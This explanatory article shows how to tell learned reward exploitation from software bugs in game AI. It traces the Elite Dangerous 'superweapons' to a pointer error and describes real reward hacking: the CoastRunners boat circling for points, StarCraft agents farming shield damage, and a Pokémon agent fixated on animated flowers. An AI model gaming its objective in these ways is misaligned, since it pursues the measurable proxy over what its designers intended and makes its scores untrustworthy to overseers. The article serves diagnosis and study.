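# Telling learned reward exploitation from software bugs in game AI

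## What can cause a game AI to do something nobody intended?

In video games, artificial intelligence (game AI) is the software that controls the characters no human is playing, such as an enemy soldier, a rival driver or a goalkeeper. Developers call them non-player characters, or NPCs. When an NPC does something its makers never planned, the cause may be an ordinary programming error. If the NPC was trained with machine learning, the cause may instead be that it learned a way of scoring well that its designers had overlooked, which researchers call reward hacking or specification gaming. The two can look the same on screen. When computer-controlled ships in the space game Elite Dangerous appeared with impossible weapons in 2016, news sites widely reported that an AI had invented them, but the game's programmer traced them to a faulty pointer.

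Sorting out such cases starts with how the NPC works, and most NPCs learn nothing at all.

### Scripted game AI

Most commercial game AI is scripted: developers write the rules, which change only when somebody edits them. In *Augmenting Game AI with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2026) describe the usual techniques, with examples from their employer, the publisher Electronic Arts (EA).

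The simplest design for a game AI is the finite state machine. It gives a character a fixed set of states, each with its own actions, and a list of events that move the character from one state to another. For example, the goalkeeper in the football game *EA SPORTS FC 25* spends most of the match in a positioning state and switches to a saving state when a shot is coming. The positioning state is a smaller state machine, and in one of its states the goalkeeper closes the angle between a striker and the goal.

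A behaviour tree arranges decisions as branches. Control nodes determine which branch runs. A sequence node runs its children in order, while a selector node picks among them. The leaves are actions such as reloading or taking cover. A planner works backwards from a goal. The developer lists the actions, what each one requires and changes, and a numerical weight for each. During play, the planner searches for the chain of actions that reaches the goal with the lowest total weight. The infantry in EA's shooter *Battlefield 6* combine a behaviour tree with a planner.

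These structures also use numbers that developers set by hand, such as how far a guard can see, how badly hurt a soldier must be before fleeing, and how often a ship fires. Small settings can have large effects on how clever a character looks. Dill (2013), in *What is Game AI?*, describes a cheat in the strategy game *Kohan 2*, on which he worked. Every 30 seconds or so, the computer player had a random chance to explore an area where the code had already located something good to find. Another cheat gave it a rough estimate of enemy strength in each area. No reviewer noticed either cheat, and many of the intelligent behaviours they praised were side effects of the cheating.

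Studios have reasons to stay with hand-written rules. A designer wants a particular experience, and as Dill points out, nobody knows how to write a formula for "fun" or "cool attitude" that a learning algorithm could maximise. Adoption of learned NPCs was still slow in 2025, when Liu, Cann and colleagues built two versions of an NPC for a small test shooter at the chip maker AMD (*Combining Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees for NPCs in Video Games*). One was a behaviour tree throughout, and the other was a hybrid that used the same tree but learned its individual skills. Against an aggressive opponent, the hand-written version won 59% of games and the hybrid won 53%.

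Scripted AI can also behave in ways its developers didn't expect, so a developer's surprise is weak evidence that the AI learned the behavior. Large state machines are hard to maintain, and a change in one place can cause a subtle fault in another. Rules that make sense individually can combine badly in a situation nobody tested.

Planners are harder to classify because they do search for the best-scoring option. If a designer forgets to penalize crossing a fire, the planner will send soldiers through the flames whenever that is the shortest route. This looks much like reward hacking and has a similar cause, a badly chosen number. But the planner has learned nothing, so if the designer raises the penalty for fire, the soldiers will take another route in the next match.

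### Game AI that learns

With a learning system the developers leave the behaviour itself unwritten and set up a procedure that tries things out, scores them and adjusts.

In reinforcement learning, an agent (here, the learning character) acts in the game over and over. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. In current systems, the policy is usually a neural network that maps observations, such as the ball's position, to an action. The reward function is code that returns a number after each step, and training adjusts the policy so that actions followed by more total reward become more likely. Apart from choosing the training environment, designers influence what the policy learns mainly through this number.

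Liu and colleagues published a reward function for hiding that has only two terms. The agent gets 0.001 for every step, and if the player comes into view it loses 1.0 and the episode ends. Episodes last at most 2,000 steps, so an agent that stays hidden to the end collects 2.0, while one that the player spots after 500 steps finishes on minus 0.5. The reward has no terms for walls, cover or stealth. Over ten million training steps, any behaviour that kept the agent out of sight for longer scored higher, and the designers relied on that behaviour being hiding. A reward is misspecified when some unintended behaviour scores higher than the intended one.

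Evolutionary search starts with a population of candidate policies, scores each with a fitness function, discards the worst, copies the best with random changes, and repeats. The fitness function serves the same purpose as a reward function and can go wrong in the same way. Basic imitation learning uses neither function. It instead fits a policy to recordings of human play, so that the agent does what the recorded players did in similar situations. If such an agent behaves oddly, there may be no reward for it to have exploited, so the recordings are the first place to look.

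Some released games include learned NPCs, usually as one part of a larger system. *Gran Turismo Sophy*, a driver that Sony trained by reinforcement learning, arrived in *Gran Turismo 7* in February 2023 and became a permanent feature that November, according to Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy, Five Years On* (2026). In the shooter *ARC Raiders*, the studio Embark used reinforcement learning for the walking of its large legged robots and left the higher-level decisions to behaviour trees and similar tools. Martin Singh-Blom, who leads machine-learning research at Embark, gave an example in 80 Level's *Inside the Magic of Machine Learning That Powers Enemy AI*. When a box is in front of a robot, the behaviour tree may send the robot forward, and the learned part determines whether it climbs over the box or walks around it.

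A single decision can also be partly scripted and partly learned. In the early 2000s, Spronck, Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Postma, in *Online Adaptation of Game Opponent AI with Dynamic Scripting*, gave each type of opponent in a role-playing game a set of hand-written rules, 20 for a fighter and 50 for a wizard. Before each fight, the program drew a few of these rules at random, favouring those with higher weights. Afterwards, it raised the weights of rules that had led to success and lowered the others, so it learned which hand-written rules to use.

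That system kept learning while people played, which is rare. Normally the studio trains the policy, tests it and ships it frozen, so its parameters no longer change. Spronck and colleagues explain that learning during play is difficult because it has to be quick to compute, cope with randomness, keep opponents challenging, and work from the few encounters a single player has. They ruled out neural networks, evolutionary algorithms and ordinary reinforcement learning because these learn too slowly from so few encounters. Faster hardware has since eased part of the problem, but studios still have reason to freeze a policy, because they can test a fixed one before release and have much less idea what it would do after a month of learning from players.

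Players may see new behavior from a frozen policy because they keep putting it in new situations, or because the studio has replaced it in an update. They may mistake either for learning. *ARC Raiders* players came to believe that the robots were studying their habits and hiding places. The game's design director, Virgil Watkins, told PC Gamer (*Congrats, you played yourself, Arc Raiders' machines aren't actually learning*) that machine learning covers only walking and navigation, and that the studio's designers create the rest. Singh-Blom told 80 Level that the robots seem to improve because the team builds training scenarios to encourage behavior it likes, perhaps after seeing it in a player's video. So some of the robots' movement did change over time, but the learning took place at Embark between updates, in training that people there had chosen.

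### Two separate questions

Reports of strange NPC behaviour tend to conflate two questions that must be answered separately. The first is whether an optimisation process produced the behaviour. The second is whether there is a defect and, if so, whether it is in the game, the reward or the training code.

Here, an optimisation process means any training that lastingly changes how the character acts. This includes reinforcement learning and evolutionary search, but not the planner that sent soldiers through the fire.

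A software bug is code that does not do what its programmer meant it to. This definition is narrower than everyday usage, in which players call anything annoying a bug, and it helps separate bugs from badly chosen rewards. A reward function can run exactly as its programmer meant and still reward the wrong behavior. The mistake is then in what the programmer asked for, so checking the code against the programmer's intentions will not reveal it.

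Putting the two questions together gives six common situations. The examples are invented.

| Cause | Did training produce it? | Where is the defect? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software bug, no learner | No | Game code | A guard walks into walls because the code reads a door's width in the wrong unit. |
| Designed rules interacting | No | In the design; each rule works as written | Two guards, each under a rule to let others through a door first, stand there all night. |
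| Learner exploiting a flawed reward | Yes | Reward function | A driver that earns points for overtaking slows down, lets a rival by and overtakes again. |
| Learner exploiting an environment bug | Yes | Game or simulator code | A driver that earns points for fast laps learns to hit a barrier at the one angle that lets cars through. |
| Learner damaged by a training-code bug | Yes, from faulty information | Training code | A script leaves rival cars out of a driver's observations, and the finished driver steers into them. |
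| No such behaviour | No | None | Players report that guards have learned their hiding places; the guards have searched the same five spots since release. |

Some of these causes overlap. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define their subject as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". They include the exploitation of simulator bugs because they take a task's specification to cover the training environment as well as the reward. On that view, the overtaking driver and the barrier driver are two instances of one problem, and the learning algorithm worked correctly in both. That seems to explain why the behaviour arose, but someone repairing it still needs to know which part of the code to change.

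A software bug can also cause reward exploitation. Suppose a programmer means to subtract a point for every collision but types a plus sign. An agent trained with this reward will learn to crash because crashing earns points. Its behaviour is then both the result of a bug and learned reward exploitation.

In a hybrid game, where only some components are learned, the question of whether training caused a behavior has to be asked about the right component. Singh-Blom recalled an internal video of a leaper, one of the *ARC Raiders* robots, inside a dome that the team had not known it could enter. He said an explosion may have pushed it in or it may have squeezed through, but the people who built the robot could not tell which. If it squeezed through, its learned walking contributed, whereas if an explosion pushed it in, the cause was the game's physics.

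### Why the answer matters

Software bugs are repaired differently from learned exploits. When a scripted guard walks into walls because its code uses the wrong unit of measurement, a programmer corrects the unit and the guard stops doing it. The correction may cause another problem, but the old fault can't come back by itself.

Fixing one exploit of a flawed reward can leave the underlying incentive in place. A racing AI rewarded for overtaking may learn to let a rival by so that it can overtake again. If the developers respond by rewarding only one overtake of each car per lap, the reward still favours overtaking over finishing well, and a retrained driver may learn to drop back through the whole field and pass every car once. Fixing an environment bug doesn't change a policy that has already learned to exploit it. If a driver has learned to steer through a barrier that should be solid,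 and the developers fix the barrier, its frozen policy will keep steering at the barrier and the car will crash. The developers also have to retrain the policy, which may then learn to exploit another bug.

A week before an exhibition race in July 2021, Sony's *Gran Turismo Sophy* was ramming opponents and blocking aggressively in internal tests. Testers at Polyphony Digital, the studio behind the game, warned that officials would disqualify it. There was no ramming rule to delete, so the team redesigned the reward parameters, then trained and tested new agents within the week, as Sony AI recounts. After the public release, Peter Wurman of Sony AI said in GTPlanet's *What’s Next for Gran Turismo Sophy?* (2023) that his team was examining reports of anomalous behaviour to see whether it could improve the training. Kazunori Yamauchi, who heads Polyphony Digital, explained in GTPlanet's *How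 “Gran Turismo Sophy” Actually Works* that the old AI ran on if-then rules, whereas the network holds many implicit ones, and a specific behaviour that would be simple to write as a rule is hard to train into it.

Retraining also takes time and carries risk. When Sestini and colleagues tried a learned positioning system for the *FC 25* goalkeeper, a full training run took about 12 hours and a targeted correction took two to four. They warn that repeated corrections raise the risk of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses skills it had already learned. If a studio mistakes a coding error for a learned exploit, it may spend those hours and take that risk without fixing the error. A studio that patches a learned exploit as if it were a coding error may well see the behaviour return in a new form after the next round of training.

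Outside game studios, researchers use these incidents as evidence about learning systems in general. Krakovna and colleagues had gathered around 60 examples of specification gaming by 2020, and they expect the problem to grow as algorithms improve, because a stronger learner can find intricate solutions that a weaker one would miss. A bug in a scripted game has no bearing on that prediction, even if it makes an NPC look ingenious to players.

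## What caused the superweapons in Elite Dangerous?

Elite Dangerous is an online space game by Frontier Developments in which players share a galaxy with each other and with computer-controlled (NPC) ships. In late May 2016, Frontier released an update called The Engineers (version 2.1), and within days players were posting videos of NPC ships with guns that nobody could buy. Plasma accelerators, which are normally slow, heavy weapons, fired like machine guns. Within a week, the programmer whose code was at fault explained publicly that a memory error had caused the problem. His explanation doesn't involve learning.

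### From the update to the patch

The update takes its name from characters who live on remote planets and modify the parts (modules) of a player's ship. Frontier's change notes say that NPC ships could use modified modules too. The studio also made higher-ranked NPCs better at fighting in the same update. Eurogamer reported in *Elite: Dangerous' latest expansion caused AI spaceships to unintentionally create super weapons* (2016) that players found NPC ships were pulling them out of high-speed travel to fight much more often. A player who lost a ship that week might therefore have met a better pilot, an upgraded gun, a broken gun, or some mixture of these.

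Players gathered evidence of broken guns in a thread on Frontier's forum, *2.1 Discussion on AI weapon spam "rate of fire" bug* (2016). One player, who was happy to fire two plasma shots in five seconds, estimated that an NPC in a video had fired about 50 in that time. Another had met a ship that launched five to seven plasma balls at once in a shotgun-like spread. A third had lost a large warship and 22 million credits, the game's currency. One player found the fault on a friendly police ship and followed the ship around to collect bounties on its victims.

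Players disagreed about whether this was a fault. Some, who had long believed that Frontier let NPCs cheat, thought the guns were working as intended. They pointed to a tweet in which the developer of the combat AI responded to one of the videos by criticising how the victim had managed his shields. Others in the thread guessed at coding errors. One suspected that the program never set a variable, and another that someone had typed a comma in place of a decimal point, which would turn a 3.250% increase into one of 3,250%.

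When a player fires a plasma accelerator, the ship heats up and its store of weapon power drains, but the NPCs in the videos fired dozens of shots without any visible sign of either. One player, who couldn't see the code, reasonably but wrongly concluded that NPC guns must run on their own set of numbers, despite Frontier's assurances that NPCs and players follow the same rules.

On 31 May Frontier removed almost all of the Engineers' upgrades from NPC ships, which it could do from its own servers without a patch. It also opened two forum threads to collect further evidence, one about bugged weapons and one about NPCs that attacked for no obvious reason.

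At the start of June, Zac Antonaci, Frontier's head of community management, wrote that a networking issue appeared to have "allowed the NPC AI to merge weapon stats and abilities", producing weapons such as a rail gun with the fire rate of a pulse laser. Mark Allen, a programmer on the game, gave the full technical explanation in the players' thread. By the evening of 1 June, a player had copied Allen's post to another forum, in *Adjustment to NPC weapon configuration* (2016).

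Frontier released the patch on 3 June. *Patch Notes Update Elite Dangerous* (Brett C, 2016) lists "Fix NPCs ending up with overpowered hybrid weapons" among the changes. Eurogamer reported that Frontier also promised to refund the insurance costs of everyone who had lost a ship between the update and the patch.

### How a railgun came to fire twelve shots

Allen explained that every module in the game has several blocks of data, covering things like power consumption, health and vulnerability to overheating. A gun also has a block of weapon data with about 40 to 50 values. Some are obvious, such as range and rate of fire, and others are obscure, such as how fast a beam fades after the pilot releases the trigger. The game accepts almost any combination of values. For example, Allen wrote that setting a pulse laser's rounds per shot to 12 turns it into a laser shotgun. Players' ships, NPC ships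 and space stations all use this same system, so NPCs had no separate set of numbers.

The gun finds its values through a pointer, which is an address in the computer's memory. Allen called it a cached pointer, meaning that the gun stores the address for reuse. Before the update, this pointer always led to fixed data that the game had loaded from its files. Fixed data was no longer enough once the Engineers were added, because a modified railgun has different values from the standard one. Allen therefore changed the code so that the pointer could also lead to a block of data that the game assembles from a standard weapon and a set of modifications. The rest of the program could still read weapon data as before.

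The superweapons arose from the way players' computers share the work of running NPCs. At any moment, one player's machine has authority over a given NPC, meaning it simulates that ship. If the player moves out of range, another player's machine takes over. Allen found that a specific sequence of events during this transfer could leave a gun with a pointer to the wrong place. Some performance optimisations contributed, as did what he described as his minor misunderstanding of an obscure networking function.

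Programmers call this a dangling pointer, an address that remains in use after the memory there no longer holds the right data. Such a pointer often leads to garbage, and the program crashes or fails a check for impossible values. In Elite, the wrong address always held a valid block of weapon data. Each value was sensible for some weapon, but not this one, so none of Frontier's checks were triggered.

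Allen's main example is a railgun whose pointer led to the data for a slugshot, a shotgun-like weapon that fires 12 rounds at once. In his words, the railgun "thought it was a slugshot". In terms of the code, this is what happened when an NPC pulled the trigger:

1. The firing code followed the pointer and read the slugshot's values. It used them to work out the ammunition, the timing, the power to consume and the heat to generate.
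2. The same values set the number of rounds per shot, so the code ordered 12 shots.
3. The weapon manager, a part of the program that does not use the cached pointer, carried out the order. It still had the gun correctly listed as a railgun, so it fired 12 railgun shots.

The NPC could therefore fire 12 railgun shots for the heat and power of one slugshot blast. This solves the puzzle about heat, because the ships in the videos did generate heat and use power when they fired, but in the amounts set for the slugshot.

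In his tests, Allen saw cannons that fired as fast as multi-cannons. His favourite was a huge plasma accelerator with a beam laser's data, which fired on every frame, or each time the game redrew the picture. Nearly any two weapons could combine like this. The effect varied with the machine where the fault occurred. In many cases the extra shots were only a visual glitch, but more rarely they did damage.

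### How well the explanation fits

Allen was in a good position to know the cause because he had written the changed code, made the mistake he described, and seen the hybrids in his own testing. He did not report a formal replay test, in which developers feed recorded inputs to the game without the AI, but his explanation can be checked against what players saw.

One implication of Allen's explanation is that players' own guns should never go wrong in this way. A player's ship stays on the player's machine because, as Allen pointed out, players can't move out of range of themselves. Before he posted, players had already noticed that none of them could reproduce the fault on their own ships, and some took this as proof that NPCs had special rules. Allen's account explains it with the same rules for everybody. Because this was already known, it supports his account less than a new prediction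 would, but it counts against some of the rival guesses. For example, a misplaced decimal point in weapon data that everyone uses should have produced some absurd guns for players too.

The fault should also have become rarer after 31 May. Allen wrote that its frequency depended, more or less, on how many modified weapons were in the session, so removing most of them would reduce the problem without ending it. Consistent with this, one player in the thread posted a video that he thought he had recorded after the change, and another had seen people in other threads still describing the same glitch. Without counts from before and after, these reports can't show how far the rate fell. A fall alone wouldn't rule out learning either, because an AI that had learned to abuse the upgrades would have lost them on the same day.

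Javert, a volunteer moderator, inferred that the bug should not occur in solo play, where there is no second machine to take over an NPC. Allen's post does not mention solo play, and Javert asked him to confirm the inference. It does seem to follow, since Allen called the transfer between machines "the trigger at the heart of this bug". One player who had only ever played solo said he had never encountered the bug, though a single player could easily miss an uncommon bug by chance.

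The inference might also help explain why testers had not reported the problem before release. One tester said he had done most of his testing in solo play and in a private group, and had concentrated on missions rather than seeking combat. Javert thought it equally possible that the bug had been introduced by a last-minute change.

The best reason to doubt that any NPC had learned this is that the fault combined weapons indiscriminately. An agent trained to win fights would be expected to settle on the few combinations that won them, but almost any pair of weapons could turn up, including pairs that produced harmless light shows. The trigger was a transfer between players' computers, not an action a pilot takes in a fight. Allen's account requires no training, reward or choice by the NPC, so the case belongs with software bugs that involve no learner, like the scripted guard who walks into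 walls because of a wrong unit.

However, Allen was explaining only the weapons. He did not describe how NPC pilots choose targets or manoeuvre, and he did not say that no part of the NPC system used machine learning, so that broader claim needs other evidence. The pointer error would have produced the same hybrid weapons whether the pilots followed a script or a learned policy.

He also said that he had fixed the problem he found but couldn't promise that it was the last. Allen's explanation doesn't cover two other reported problems. Some players had reported NPCs that recharged their shields again and again without the usual drawbacks. Javert had seen reports that NPC weapons still had some of the Engineers' special effects after 31 May, and guessed that this was a separate matter.

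### The separate complaint about aggression

Players also complained that NPCs attacked them even when they had no bounty and little cargo worth stealing. The pointer error can't explain this, because it affected what guns fired, not whether NPCs started fights.

Frontier kept the two complaints separate from the beginning, with separate threads for evidence and, later, separate items in the patch. Players in Elite can support one of several political powers, some of which belong to the same superpower. Certain NPCs were meant to attack only supporters of opposing powers, and the patch stopped them from attacking players on their own superpower's side. Two other changes made high-ranked NPCs less common. The change to attacks looks like a fix to a hand-written rule, while the changes to ranks adjust the difficulty.

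One participant in the thread had asked for this separation before Frontier explained anything, worried that the studio would respond to the broken guns by making the improved pilots worse. At the start of June, Antonaci told players that the AI had "in no way been reduced" and that Frontier had so far only taken away the Engineers' weapons. If the studio had believed that the pilots were inventing weapons, it would have been odd to leave them unchanged.

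### How the press told the story

Kotaku UK published *Elite's AI Created Super Weapons and Started Hunting Players. Skynet is Here* (2016) about two days after Allen's post went public. Skynet is the computer system that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. The headline merges the weapon bug with the aggression complaint. The article opens by blaming a bug and quotes Antonaci at length, but it also says that the AI "was crafting super weapons that the designers had never intended".

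PC Gamer made a stronger claim in *Elite Dangerous patch stops AI developing WMDs*, writing that the AI was "building entirely new WMDs beyond the scope of Elite's weapon tables". According to Allen, however, both halves of a hybrid came from weapon data already in the game, and only the pairing was new. UploadVR ran the headline *Elite Dangerous Developers Accidentally Create A Skynet-Style Rogue AI*. Eurogamer more carefully attributed the weapons to a networking issue, though it still wrote in its headline that AI spaceships created them.

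Some of this comes from Antonaci's own wording. He wrote that the issue had "allowed the NPC AI to merge" weapon statistics, and a reader without the code could easily picture an AI taking advantage of an opening. Players often use "the AI" to mean just the computer-controlled ships, and those ships did end up with merged weapons. Antonaci also joked that his team did not think the AI had become sentient "in a Skynet-style uprising", and reporters took their comparison from that joke.

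The update's new crafting system probably added to the confusion. Kotaku UK and UploadVR both wrote that the AI had access to crafting, which makes it easy to imagine the AI inventing weapons. Frontier wrote in its change notes only that NPC ships could use modified modules, which is quite different from designing them.

Reporters could have identified the cause correctly at the time. Massively OP, a site that covers online games, pointed readers to the technical breakdown and said weapon values had combined in ways they should not have.

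### How lists of AI failures recorded it

The press version soon entered the research literature. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, listed "Game NPCs designed unauthorized superweapons" in a timeline of AI failures, citing the Kotaku UK article. They warned that most media examples of AI failure turn out, on closer examination, to have other causes, and they intended their list to include only "failures of intended intelligence". The Elite case was a pointer error, so it does not meet that standard. It qualifies only on what they described as the most extreme interpretation, under which any software with an "if statement" is a form of AI and all its bugs are AI failures.

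The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems, lists the case as Incident 38, *Game AI System Produces Imbalanced Game*. It describes an AI system that "went rogue" and began to create impossibly powerful weapons. A longer description adds that the update allowed the system to develop the game's adversaries to compete better against the player. The record draws on 11 articles, including later round-ups such as TechRepublic's "Top 10 AI failures of 2016", but does not include Allen's post.

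The database labels the nature of the problem "Specification", which it defines as any case in which the system's behaviour "did not align with the true intentions of its designer, operator, etc". Almost every software bug fits that definition, so the label is not evidence that a reward was involved, though readers who know the research on specification gaming may take it to mean that an AI exploited a badly chosen objective. The alternatives were "Robustness", for systems that operate unsafely because of their surroundings or inputs, and "Assurance", for systems that people could not adequately monitor or control. None of the three is reserved for ordinary coding errors, so "Specification" is a defensible choice.

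Several other entries in the record are just as easy to misread.

| Field | Entry in the database | How it compares with Allen's account |
|---|---|---|
| Nature of the problem | Specification | Fits, because the definition covers nearly any unintended behaviour |
| AI technique | Game AI | Fits scripted and learned NPCs alike |
| Application | Procedural content generation (software that creates game material automatically) | Misleading: the hybrids came from a misdirected pointer |
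| Data the system used or trained on | Videogame play | Allen mentions no training and no recorded play |
| Level of autonomy | Unclear/unknown | A fair entry, since he does not describe the pilots |
| Main cause, in a separate set of machine-assigned labels | AI | The cause was an error in the code that handles weapon data |

The people who maintain such databases know that classifying incidents is difficult. An account of the AI Incident Database in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) disclaims any single canonical truth about an incident and acknowledges that the database still lacked a rigorous technical taxonomy. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) reports that the database now hosts several taxonomies, some based on cause and others on harm, but that none has been applied to the whole collection. Counting the incidents under "Specification"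 would therefore not give the number of learned exploits.

The case also appears in the best-known list of specification gaming, which Victoria Krakovna introduced in *Specification gaming examples in AI* (2018). A copy of her spreadsheet from April 2024, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has a row called "Superweapons". The row begins with the claim that the AI "started crafting overly powerful weapons", then quotes Antonaci's sentence about a networking issue, which points to a different cause. It cites the Kotaku UK article and credits Stuart Armstrong, who had collected examples of misbehaving AIs on the forum LessWrong.

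The Elite Dangerous row does not belong in Krakovna's list by her definition, which requires a behaviour to satisfy the stated objective and was meant for those that are "clearly hacks". Nobody has identified an objective that the hybrid weapons satisfied, or a process that searched for them. One mistaken row barely weakens the list, since most of the others describe systems that researchers trained or evolved. The row also does not corroborate Yampolskiy and Spellchecker's entry, because both rely on the same Kotaku UK article.

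## What does exploitation of a flawed reward look like?

In the cases below, the games ran as programmed and the learning algorithms worked, but the agents did something useless because the reward favoured it. Researchers could immediately name the objective this behaviour satisfied because they had chosen it, whereas nobody could name an objective that the hybrid weapons in Elite Dangerous satisfied.

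### When a reward can be hacked

Designers can rarely reward exactly what they want, so they reward something measurable that usually goes along with it. This stand-in is called a proxy. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of how a proxy can fail. Roughly, a proxy is hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. More exactly, two reward functions R₁ and R₂ are hackable, relative to a set of policies Π and an environment, if Π contains policies π and π′ such that

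J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

The symbols have these meanings:

- R₁ is the proxy, which training uses, and R₂ is the true reward, which scores what the designers wanted.
- π and π′ are the policies before and after the change, and Π is the set of all policies under consideration.
- J₁(π) is the expected return of π under R₁, meaning the total reward that π collects in an episode, averaged over chance. J₂(π) is the same under R₂. Later rewards may count for less: a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1.
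- The environment is everything except the reward: the possible states and actions, the rules by which actions change states, the starting states and γ.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans a house. The owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally. If the robot earns a point only for the attic, it scores higher for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, even though the owner would prefer the two clean rooms. If it earns a point each for the attic and the bedroom, a higher score never means a result the owner likes less, even though the reward still leaves out the kitchen.

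Skalse and colleagues proved that if Π includes every policy that may choose its actions at random, two rewards are hackable unless they rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same return. Nearly every practical reward is therefore hackable, so we learn little about a particular agent from knowing that its game's reward is hackable. To show that an agent exploited its reward, we have to show that training moved it towards a policy like π′.

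### A race with a loop in it

Suppose a boat race ends when the boat crosses the finish line or after 1,000 steps, whichever comes first. The targets along the course are worth 40 points in total. Three more targets off to one side are worth a point each and reappear shortly after the boat hits them. A boat that circles these three collects 3 points every 10 steps, or 300 by the time limit.

The designers want boats to finish, so let the true reward be 1 for finishing and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. A boat that switches from finishing to circling raises its proxy return from 40 to 300 and lowers its true return from 1 to 0. This makes the proxy hackable, and an agent that trains for long enough may well find the loop.

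An obvious fix is to add a bonus for finishing. The bonus must exceed 260 points, because going straight to the line scores 40 and circling scores 300. Even with a bonus of 100 points, circling would still score more than twice as much as going straight to the line.

That calculation compares only two policies. If the course takes 200 steps, a boat could circle for 800 steps, collect 240 points and still finish in time.

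| Policy | No bonus | Bonus of 100 | Bonus of 261 | No bonus, targets never reappear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the finish | 40 | 140 | 301 | 40 |
| Circle until time runs out | 300 | 300 | 300 | 3 |
| Circle for 800 steps, then finish | 280 | 380 | 541 | 43 |

Circling before finishing adds 240 points whatever the size of the bonus. A large bonus gets the boat over the line eventually, but the boat still scores more by circling first. Designers who record only whether boats finish, and not their finishing times, would miss this and think they had solved the problem.

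If the targets stop reappearing, the loop yields its 3 points only once, and finishing beats looping even without a bonus for finishing. The best policy then collects the three extra targets and goes on to the finish, for a total of 43 points. Another option is to deduct more than 0.325 points per step, which makes going straight to the finish the best of the three policies.

The targets along the course are meant to guide the boat towards the finish. Adding such intermediate rewards is called reward shaping, and researchers use it when the final goal is too rare or distant to learn from. Krakovna and colleagues warn that shaping can change which policy is best unless it is potential-based. In potential-based shaping, the designer gives every state a number, its potential, and the agent receives the change in potential at each step. (With discounting, the new state's potential is first multiplied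 by γ.) If the potential is the distance covered along the course, a boat gains points as it advances and loses the same number as it goes back, so a full circle earns nothing.

### Points that renew themselves

OpenAI ran into almost exactly this problem in 2016 with CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players earn points by hitting targets along the route, and the game doesn't directly reward progress round the course. OpenAI used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect the goal of finishing the race (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, 2016).

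The trained agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its turns to arrive just as they reappeared. It kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, and it did not finish the race. Even so, it scored 20 percent higher on average than human players.

The agent would have looked successful to anyone who saw only its score. OpenAI does not describe how the team noticed the problem, but it is obvious to anyone watching the boat. More important for the diagnosis, OpenAI reports that the loop earned more than an agent could get by completing the course normally, which rules out the simplest alternative, that the agent was just a bad driver. OpenAI did not report a fix, but it suggested three possible remedies: training on recordings of human play, adding a little human feedback, or inferring from many similar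 games that the goal of a race is to finish.

CoastRunners has since become a standard example, and some details have changed in retellings. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, more than half of them newly told by the researchers involved. Its CoastRunners entry quotes OpenAI's post, so it is not independent evidence. The entry also calls CoastRunners an Atari game, which seems to be a mistake. OpenAI's post never mentions Atari. It describes experiments with Universe, a platform for training agents on many kinds of software, which OpenAI had released about two weeks earlier. The announcement, *Universe* (2016), lists Atari games separately from Flash games, which ran in a web browser, and reports experiments on "several racing Flash games". CoastRunners was probably one of these, although the announcement doesn't name it.

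The platform matters a little for diagnosis because Universe could read an Atari game's score from memory but used a neural network to read a Flash game's score off the screen. A misread score would have been a bug in the training code, and the agent might have learned to seek points that did not exist. Nothing suggests that this happened in CoastRunners, where the reappearing targets account for the high score.

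The rules of combat can also create a renewable reward. In *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019), the task is to win small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. A separate learning agent controls each unit on one side, and the game's scripted AI controls the other side. The default reward is shaped, so agents earn points for damaging and killing enemies, plus a bonus for winning.

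Units of the Protoss, one of the game's races, have shields that recover if nobody hits them for a while, and the reward counted damage to shields. Mikayel Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that the agents learned to exploit this by repeatedly letting a Protoss unit's shields recover and damaging them again when they could have killed the unit.

Suppose a unit has 100 points of health and 50 of shield. An agent that kills it before the shield recovers gets credit for 150 points of damage. Each time the shield fully recovers, the agent can get credit for another 50, and only the time limit restricts how often it can recover. The bonus for winning may not stop the agent from exploiting this, for the same reason that the finishing bonus did not stop the boat from circling first.

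Samvelyan and colleagues measured the win rate separately from the reward. They paused training every 10,000 steps to run 32 test battles and recorded the percentage won, counting a battle that ran out of time as a defeat. Agents that cycled until time ran out would have had a high reward and a low win rate, but agents that cycled for a while and then won would have scored well on both. Samvelyan gave no figures in his account, so it is unclear which happened, and he did not say how the team noticed the exploit. Dharna and colleagues mention that a patch ended the exploit but do not describe the patch. The benchmark also offers a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, under which farming shields earns nothing, though agents then get much less guidance during training.

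### Flowers, coordinates and healing

The role-playing game Pokémon Red (1996) is difficult for a learning agent because the agent may press buttons tens of thousands of times before achieving anything important. Peter Whidden, who trained agents to play it, therefore began by rewarding them for seeing new things. As he explained to Dharna and colleagues, his program stored shrunken screenshots and compared the current screen with them at each step. If none was similar enough, the program rewarded the agent and stored the new screen.

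At first this worked, and the agent quickly left the starting room and went outdoors. Then it stayed in one part of the starting town. Whidden found that the area had animated water, flowers and walking characters. Their changing combinations kept producing screens that counted as new, so the agent could get more reward by standing there than by travelling to the next town. He raised the threshold for how different a screen had to be, and the agent began to explore the rest of the map.

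Whidden's account gives few numbers, but unlike the CoastRunners post, it includes a test of the cause. He changed the suspected part of the reward without changing the flowers, and the behaviour stopped, which is good evidence that the reward caused it.

Researchers call this the noisy TV problem, after an agent that seeks novelty and gets stuck in front of a screen of static. In October 2024 Whidden, under the name PWhiddy, released a new version of his code in *Train RL agents to play Pokemon Red*. It rewards the agent for reaching new map coordinates, which moving flowers do not change.

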